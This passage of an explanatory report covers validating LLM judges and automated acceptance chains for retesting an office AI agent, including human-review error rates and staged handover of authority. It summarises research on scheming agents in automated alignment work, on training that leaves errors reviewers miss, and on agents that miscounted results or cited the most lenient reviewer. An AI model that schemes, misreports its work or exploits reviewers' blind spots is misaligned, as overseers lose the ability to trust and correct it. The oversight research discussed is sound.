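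The mix of failure types also matters. If only two of the 59 seeded failures are calendar invitations, a judge that misses half of such failures still has a one in four chance of catching both.

### What validation studies found

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, validated a judge that performs well by the usual measures. Their benchmark has AI agents carry out long data analyses, and the judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Three people divided 450 of the answers between them and marked them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with it 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. Yet 22 of the 225 answers that the judge had passed were wrong, or nearly 10%. (The paper's breakdown of the results adds up to 229 passes, which barely changes the share.)

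In this sample, the judge caught 212 of 234 wrong answers and wrongly failed 9 of 216 right ones. With those error rates, it would report a failure rate of about 5% for an agent that fails 1% of the time. Xu and colleagues chose equal numbers of passes and failures, but the full benchmark has more failures, and adjusting for that raises the 5% to roughly 7%. The judge is accurate enough to compare models that score between 32% and 48%, but not to apply a 1% limit. It was also one of the five models compared, but it came last, so any bias in its own favour was not enough to lift it from last place.

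A perfect result on one set of cases may not carry over to another. Bowen Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, studied cases where two programmers change the same lines of a program and someone has to combine their work. One judge compared each proposed solution with the one the developers had chosen. A second judge, which did not see the developers' solution, decided whether the proposal was reasonable.

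| Judge | Material | Bad solutions | Bad solutions that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with the developers' solution | Output of older merging tools | 111 | 0 |
| Doesn't see the developers' solution | Small blind sample | 4 | 2 |
| Compares with the developers' solution | Language-model output that failed a structural check | 5 | 4 |

The first two rows are consistent because they describe different judges, and four bad solutions are too few to estimate the second judge's miss rate. The third row matters most because it describes the same judge as the first. If the 111 cases were independent, the judge's perfect record on them would put its miss rate below 2.7%. But several tools worked on the same conflicts, so the cases are not fully independent. More importantly, the new solutions came from language models and had different faults, such as code that Java can't parse.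 The judge was given only the disputed lines, while the structural check covered the whole file, so the judge may have lacked the information it needed.

Bowen Shen concludes that an ordinary program should check structure. Similarly, the office agent's developers can have a program compare the mail server's record with the list of approved recipients, and use the judge only when it is unclear what the user approved.

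The first judge also rejected 64 of 181 acceptable solutions. That strictness is tolerable in a study meant to give a conservative estimate, but a chain that flagged 35% of good runs would never accept a fix.

Maiorano's chain did much worse when compared with human judgment. Two people independently assessed 60 of the assistant's responses, of which the chain had passed 40 and failed 20. The kappa between the chain's verdicts and theirs was 0.17 for one person and 0.00, the level expected by chance, for the other. Maiorano attributes this to the chain measuring things that readers can't see. It had failed 16 of the 20 responses for taking too long and the other four for problems such as sending the question through the wrong part of the system.

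If slow responses were hiding an agreement about quality, removing them should reveal it. The published figures allow this test only for a separate LLM judge that graded the same responses. After the 16 slow responses are removed, the chain has failed four responses and the judge nine, with none in common, and the kappa between them falls from 0.13 to about −0.14.

The explanation accounts for why readers accepted most of the responses the chain failed, but not for why they rejected some that it passed. Those wrongly passed responses matter more for a chain that accepts releases. The published agreement figures imply that one person rejected six of the 40 passes and the other rejected four. If those rates held for all passes, the assistant's average success rate would be between 83% and 88%, not 97.9%. The human labels are uncertain too, because the two people agreed on only four rejections.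 Maiorano concludes that automated checks and judgments of content complement each other, which seems right, but the chain's release decisions didn't use the LLM judge.

### From verdicts to a decision

Correct verdicts can still produce a wrong score. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI agents analyse brain scans under rules that researchers set. One hypothesis was that people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between brain networks than in the connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring and counted every statistically significant difference as support, even when it was in the opposite direction. This made support appear nearly universal, but only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis once direction was taken into account.

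The system's automated review missed the error, and a person found it by examining the code and the results. Chen, Lu and colleagues then added a check on the direction of every result and a warning whenever a general-purpose agent takes over. The office agent's chain could make the same mistake if it accepted a fix whenever the old and new failure rates differed significantly, because the new rate might be higher. The scripted agents might not reveal this, so the developers should also test the scoring program on made-up results, including some in which the fix raises the failure rate.

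Thresholds need the same kind of test. The example code that Maiorano published treats response time as a score where higher is better. As written, it would roll back a version because 95% of its responses took less than 10.5 seconds. The real chain can't have worked that way, since it promoted a version with a response time of 8 seconds.

The real chain's thresholds may have been too loose. The assistant had succeeded on about 92% to 95% of questions before the study, but the threshold was 80%, so a version that failed roughly three times as often could have passed. In the 38 runs, only one of the five thresholds rejected anything. That threshold, for how often the assistant cited evidence, rejected the first two versions. Maiorano reports that the chain never rolled back a version after promoting an earlier one. But the same chain made both decisions, so this isn't independent evidence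 that the promotions were right.

### How many human ratings to keep

Developers usually have people rate a sample of outputs, check that an LLM judge agrees with them, and then rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human ratings in the final estimate. The judge first rates every output, and people then rate a random sample. The average difference between the human and judge ratings on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall average. Because the developers control the sampling, the estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor, though a better judge makes it more precise.

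Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings:

human ratings = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

Here *N* is the number of outputs the judge rates, *n*\* is the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, and *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If a study would need 200 human ratings and *R*² is 0.70, it can use 2,000 judge ratings and 65 human ones instead. However many outputs the judge rates, the number of human ratings can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example.

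People should rate more outputs of the types for which the judge is worse at predicting human ratings. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 outputs of each of two types, and its ratings predict human ratings with an *R*² of 0.8 for one type and 0.3 for the other. The most efficient design needs 33 human ratings of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total, while a badly chosen split needs 195 for the same precision. *R*² has to come from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few human ratings.

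The two-stage design saves far fewer human ratings when failures are rare. For the judge that catches 80% of failures and flags 2% of good runs, *R*² is only about 0.22 at a true failure rate of 1%. Matching the precision of 1,000 human ratings would take at least 780. A judge that caught 95% of failures and flagged 0.1% of good runs would reduce this to about 140. The design is therefore better suited to measuring common qualities, such as whether the office agent's messages are clear, than to checking a 1% limit on unauthorised messages. For rare failures, the developers will learn more from seeded failures and from reading every flagged run.

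### A protocol for validating the chain

The office agent's company can treat the chain as another system that has to pass a test before anyone relies on it:

1. Before the validation, the security department fixes the chain's own acceptance criterion. It might require both scripted agents to get exactly the expected results, the judge to catch at least 92 of 93 seeded failures, and no more than one false alarm in 1,000 good runs. It also sets the number of attempts.
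2. People label a fresh set of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Nobody may have used these transcripts to write the judge's instructions. The set includes randomly chosen passes, because seeded failures cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.
3. The seeded failures go through the same steps as ordinary runs, in the same format. Where possible, a script produces them inside the test environment, so that they test the recording of messages as well as the judge.
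4. The company reports missed failures and false alarms for each kind of message. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a judge, on a version of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. To claim a miss rate below 5% for calendar invitations alone, the company needs at least 59 seeded invitations.
5. The company repeats the validation when any part of the chain changes.

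Validating an automated chain is a lot of work for a single fix. People who read 299 random transcripts and find no failures have already done the smallest possible retest themselves. Validation makes sense when the company expects to use the chain for many fixes.

Later validations can reuse some of the work. CAISI stores the labels from its human reviews for this purpose. What the company has to repeat depends on what has changed:

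| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | The stored human-labelled cases and the seeded failures |
| The agent's model | A human check of its new transcripts, and seeded failures that resemble its mistakes |
| The scenarios or the environment | Both scripted agents on every scenario, and human labels for new kinds of case |

If the developers tune the judge's instructions on the seeded failures, they need new seeded failures for the final test. A supplier may also change the judge without telling anyone. To detect this, the chain can grade the same small set of labelled transcripts before each retest and stop if its verdicts differ from last time by more than their usual variation. Until the chain passes its validation again, it can still reject fixes, but a person has to approve any that it accepts.

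## When is human review still needed, and how well does it work?

Until the office agent's acceptance chain has passed validation, nobody knows how often it is wrong, so a person has to approve every fix it accepts. This review only helps if the person notices errors the chain misses, and in several experiments reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors researchers had planted.

### Why people should decide first

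Nobody knows how often an unvalidated chain is wrong, and its mistakes may all be of the same kind. Suppose a fifth of the office agent's unauthorised messages are calendar invitations. A judge that misses every invitation then has the same average miss rate as one that misses a fifth of failures at random. The random judge would still show that a bad fix is bad, but the other would give a perfect score to a fix that only made the agent send all its unauthorised messages as invitations.

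Adding more model judges helps less than it seems to, because models share blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges from seven families that counted for only about two independent votes because the judges shared errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The office agent's judge also has to detect an omission, because it must notice when the user's approval is missing.

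A false acceptance matters more when the company can't undo its effects. If the company wrongly accepts a fix that affects notes between colleagues, it can withdraw the fix the next day, but it can't take back a message that sent a customer's bank details to the wrong person.

Even a validated chain should hand some decisions to a person:

| Situation | Why the chain shouldn't decide alone |
|---|---|
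| The agent fails in a way nobody has seen before | The validation contained no such cases, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown |
| A single failure could do severe harm | No affordable number of runs can show that the failure is rare enough |
| The criterion needs judgement, such as whether "sounds good" counts as approval | The judge may apply a rule that the company never agreed to |
| Two judges disagree | At least one is wrong, and a vote may favour a shared error |
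| The agent, the judge or the test environment has changed | The error rates describe the old version |

### Errors that people and agents both miss

A person may not be able to supply the missing check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue this about plans to let AI agents do most of the research on keeping more capable AI systems safe. Under such a plan, agents and people study the next generation of agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is low enough, the new generation goes into use and helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research, and ask how it could still go wrong.

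They argue that some of the work has no clear criteria for success, and that people judge it in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about situations that are too dangerous to test. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

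Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in AI research. Agents produce more work than people can check closely, and because they share weights and training data, their errors are more alike. They also make mistakes no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow at all.

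The reason most relevant to retests is that training on human approval makes the remaining errors more likely to be ones reviewers miss. Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 bad fixes, 50 with obvious faults and 50 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch half of the bad fixes, but 45 of the 50 they miss have subtle faults. If the agent then learns from their approvals and stops making obvious mistakes, the same reviewers will catch only 10% of its bad fixes, even though they are as careful as before.

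This is mostly an argument about future systems, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in current models' work are still relatively easy to catch. They consider alignment an unusually hard case because a wrong safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the error, whereas in most fields later experiments expose the mistakes that reviewers missed. The office agent's company has an easier case, since its staff will eventually complain about unauthorised messages.

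Counting unauthorised messages also has fairly clear criteria. Human judgement is needed to decide whether the scenarios resemble real mail, or whether a fix has only moved the failure somewhere else. The chain is least able to make those decisions, and a reviewer's approval is weak evidence on them too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train agents on work that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into easier parts. They regard both approaches as unsolved.

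### What reviewers find in work that passed its tests

The best evidence for human review comes from software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 patches written by AI agents for three well-known Python projects. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check how often the tests reject good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed, even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human work.

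Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not solve the reported problem or broke something else, which tests are supposed to detect. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, estimated that AI patches that passed their tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work before a project could use them.

The adjustment for strictness shows how inconsistent the reviewers were. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. With so few patches, the true figure could be anywhere between about 54% and 80%, and METR's error bars omit this uncertainty. The maintainers also had to work without the automated checks they normally use, and the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise a patch after criticism. The newest model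 in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

Some of what reviewers know can be written into the chain as criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would accept, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark scores each submission against a weighted list of criteria, and failing any criterion marked as a blocker reduces the score to zero. The office agent's reviewers could write a criterion for each new kind of failure they find, so that they need to discover it only once.

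Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested review on much less structured work. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credit. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help. An author of each original paper then graded the result like a conference submission. The two AI-written papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

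The AI reviewers in this study had noticed many of the same faults. Each agent could send its drafts to a second agent for review, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The human reviewers added a sense of which objections mattered most.

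Kirgis and colleagues caution that two papers are limited evidence. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers would have been. Because both papers were bad, the study also can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good paper or simply reject everything.

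### How much reviewers miss

Reviewers, like judges, can be tested with planted errors, and in two trials of scientific peer review they missed most of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises both trials. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training courses improved this only modestly.

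Checking an AI's verdicts is closer to what the office agent's reviewers would do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's grades for teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the grades. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct grades. They caught 55% of the four-point errors and 29% of the two-point errors. If the office agent's reviewers did equally well on 1,000 verdicts of which ten were wrong, they would catch about four of the ten and dispute 99 correct ones.

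Reviewers can also defer to the AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

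People find a model's advice harder to reject when it comes with supporting evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they accepted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice far less often (35% instead of 92%). Reviewers would probably respond similarly to an AI judge that quotes a line from the transcript to support its verdict.

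Other studies report much lower rates of harm, but these don't contradict the mammogram experiment because they are shares of all cases, not just those in which the AI was wrong. In a randomised trial with lung pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that AI help made accuracy worse in only 0.6% of observations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, even a doctor who always follows its advice can be misled in at most 1% of cases.

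For the company, the share among wrong verdicts matters most, because the reviewer is there to catch the chain's false acceptances. A low overall rate of harm may only mean that the chain was rarely wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A person working with an AI system does not always do better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials in which doctors with access to a language model did not reliably outperform the model by itself. It also cites a study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

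Finally, reviewers disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 data analyses for major errors, without being told that AI agents had produced the work. Their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI reviewer matched the human majority on 70% of the analyses. If one reviewer's verdict would often differ from another's, a single approval is weak evidence, as is a single run of the agent.

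### More work than people can read

Reviewers in the experiments at least had time to look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

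| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the reviewers had reached their limit. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, though, since good code may need no comment.

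The loss of review seems to have done the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did the share of follow-up repairs after AI-written changes. Much of the lost review may never have prevented anything serious. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and gradual damage to the code, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

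Human review is becoming less thorough elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects write fewer comments per line of code as output grows. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

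The office agent's company would face the same limit. If its developers test 20 fixes a week on 1,000 runs each, and a person needs three minutes to read a transcript, reading them all would take 1,000 hours a week, so the company has to choose which ones people read.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking reviewers' understanding on a sample of the work. An independent auditor picks an important change and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in the oral examination of a thesis. They must have a deep understanding of the design and how it works, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can. If they fail, development that depends on the change stops until they can explain it. The method is untested, and people who understand a change can still miss its faults, but a reviewer who can't say what a fix does has no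 basis for approving it.

### Testing the reviewers

These results mean that the company should measure the error rate of human review, just as it measures the judge's. They don't support removing people from the process, because an unvalidated chain may be worse.

The security department can put seeded failures into the reviewers' ordinary queue, along with good runs that several people have checked. In METR's study, 47 accepted patches served as the good runs. Without them, readers would have attributed every rejection to faults in the AI's work. Seeded failures also give reviewers something to find when the agent is doing well, so they can no longer safely approve everything.

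The reviewers should grade blind, without knowing whether a transcript comes from the old agent or the fixed one, who made the fix, or what the chain decided. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of how willing developers would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks. For reorganisations of existing code, 146 developers were less willing if an AI had written the change, and only 21 were more willing. That suspicion may be reasonable, but a reviewer who acts on it is judging the fix by its author instead of examining it.

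Each reviewer should also record a verdict before seeing the chain's verdict. *Stuck on Suggestions* shows that people may still abandon a correct first answer, so the company should keep both verdicts and send disagreements to a third person who doesn't know whose verdict is whose. In an example from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an agent and a person audited 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86% of them. A third check of the other 14% found that both the agent and the person had made errors.

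A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers miss different errors. If reviewers each caught 44% of errors independently, two would catch 69%, three would catch 82%, and it would take six to catch more than 95%. Real reviewers find some errors hard for the same reasons, so the gain is smaller. A person and an AI judge may complement each other better than two people do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also reports that agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. The office agent's human reviewers should therefore spend less time checking whether the agent sent a message and more time judging whether the user would have wanted it to.

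### A staged handover for the office agent

The company doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. It can give the chain more authority in stages:

| Stage | What the chain may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run silently and record its verdicts | Decide on every fix without seeing those verdicts |
| 2 | Reject fixes alone | Approve every fix before release and audit some rejections |
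| 3 | Accept low-stakes fixes as well | Decide on all other fixes and audit a random sample of the chain's acceptances |

In the first stage, the company learns how the chain's decisions compare with people's before the chain's mistakes can do any harm. Because the chain and the reviewers can agree and both be wrong, the security department should include some cases where the right decision is already known. The simplest is to submit the old, unfixed agent under a new version number, which both the chain and the reviewers should reject.

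The chain is allowed to reject fixes before it is allowed to accept them because a false rejection only wastes the developers' time. It can waste a lot of time, so people should re-examine some of the rejected fixes, especially those that failed by one or two runs. The chain moves to the third stage once it has passed its validation and the reviewers' approval process has revealed no bad fix that the chain would have accepted.

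A fix is low-stakes if the company can reverse it quickly and an undetected failure would do little harm. An example is a change to how the agent writes drafts or notes to colleagues. People still review fixes that affect payments, customers or large mailing lists, however well the chain performs.

The zero-failure rule that gave 299 clean runs also applies to audits. If people audit 299 randomly chosen acceptances and find every one correct, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chain's acceptances are false. Each audit covers one accepted fix, not one transcript, so a company that accepts ten low-stakes fixes a month would need two and a half years to collect 299 audits, even if it audited every fix. The chain would almost certainly change in that time. Collecting the 59 clean audits needed to claim a rate below 5% would take about six months. Small companies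 will rarely be able to claim a rate below 1%, so they should let the chain accept only fixes for which one false acceptance in 20 would be tolerable.

The calculation also assumes that an audit always detects a false acceptance. To confirm a fix from scratch, auditors would have to read at least 299 transcripts, or about 89,000 for 299 fixes. Real audits will be shorter and will miss some false acceptances. If they detect 80% of them, the company needs 373 clean audits to make the same claim, and at 44% it needs 680. The company can estimate the detection rate by hiding known bad fixes among those it audits.

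The sample has to be random, but the company can audit riskier acceptances at a higher rate, such as half of them and a tenth of the others, if it sets those rates in advance. The estimator that Kim uses then weights each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Nobody can calculate these weights if auditors choose the cases that look interesting. Suppose the chain accepts 40 riskier fixes and 200 others, and the auditors check 20 of each and find one false acceptance in each group. The one among the riskier fixes counts as two and the other counts as ten, so the estimate is 12 false acceptances in 240, or 5%.

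The plan should also list the events that bring full review back, because a company that has enjoyed months of automatic approval will be slow to give it up:

- The supplier or the company changes the agent's model, the judge or the test environment.
- Anyone finds a kind of failure that is not in the validation set.
- The judge misses more seeded failures than its criterion allows.
- An audit or a complaint from staff reveals a false acceptance.
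- The failure rate in real use is clearly above the rate in the retest.

Any of these returns the chain to the second stage. After a false acceptance, people should also recheck the other fixes the chain has accepted since its last validation, just as a drug firm rechecks other batches that may share a fault.

### Two medical cases

Medicine has already let AI systems make some decisions alone, by two routes. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. In the deciding trial, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the system's results with those of specialist graders. The preset goals were to detect more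 than 85% of the people with disease and to clear more than 82.5% of those without it.

The system detected 87.2% of cases of the disease and cleared 90.7% of patients without it. But the 95% interval for detection began at 81.8%, so the system would have failed under a rule like the office agent's, which requires the whole interval to be on the right side of the limit. Missing about one case in eight is easier to accept in a test that patients repeat regularly, for a disease that usually develops slowly, than in an emergency room.

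Later field results show that AI screening also gets more patients examined, a benefit the accuracy trial couldn't show. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. When most patients never visit the specialist, a system can find more disease than referral does, even if it misses one case in eight. But completion rates don't show whether the system is as accurate in ordinary clinics as it was in the accuracy trial.

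Utah's approach was closer to the staged handover. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may renew drugs in that class by itself. If they found no errors in 250 independent renewals, the error rate for that class would be below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, or below about 2.4% if they noticed only half of the errors.

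The specialist graders in the eye trial produced their own answers, which the researchers compared with the system's. Physicians who see an AI's decision before making their own can defer to it, as the radiologists did with the mammograms. An initial batch of reviews is therefore much stronger evidence if the physicians decide on each renewal before seeing the AI's decision, and if someone has deliberately included a few prescriptions they should refuse.
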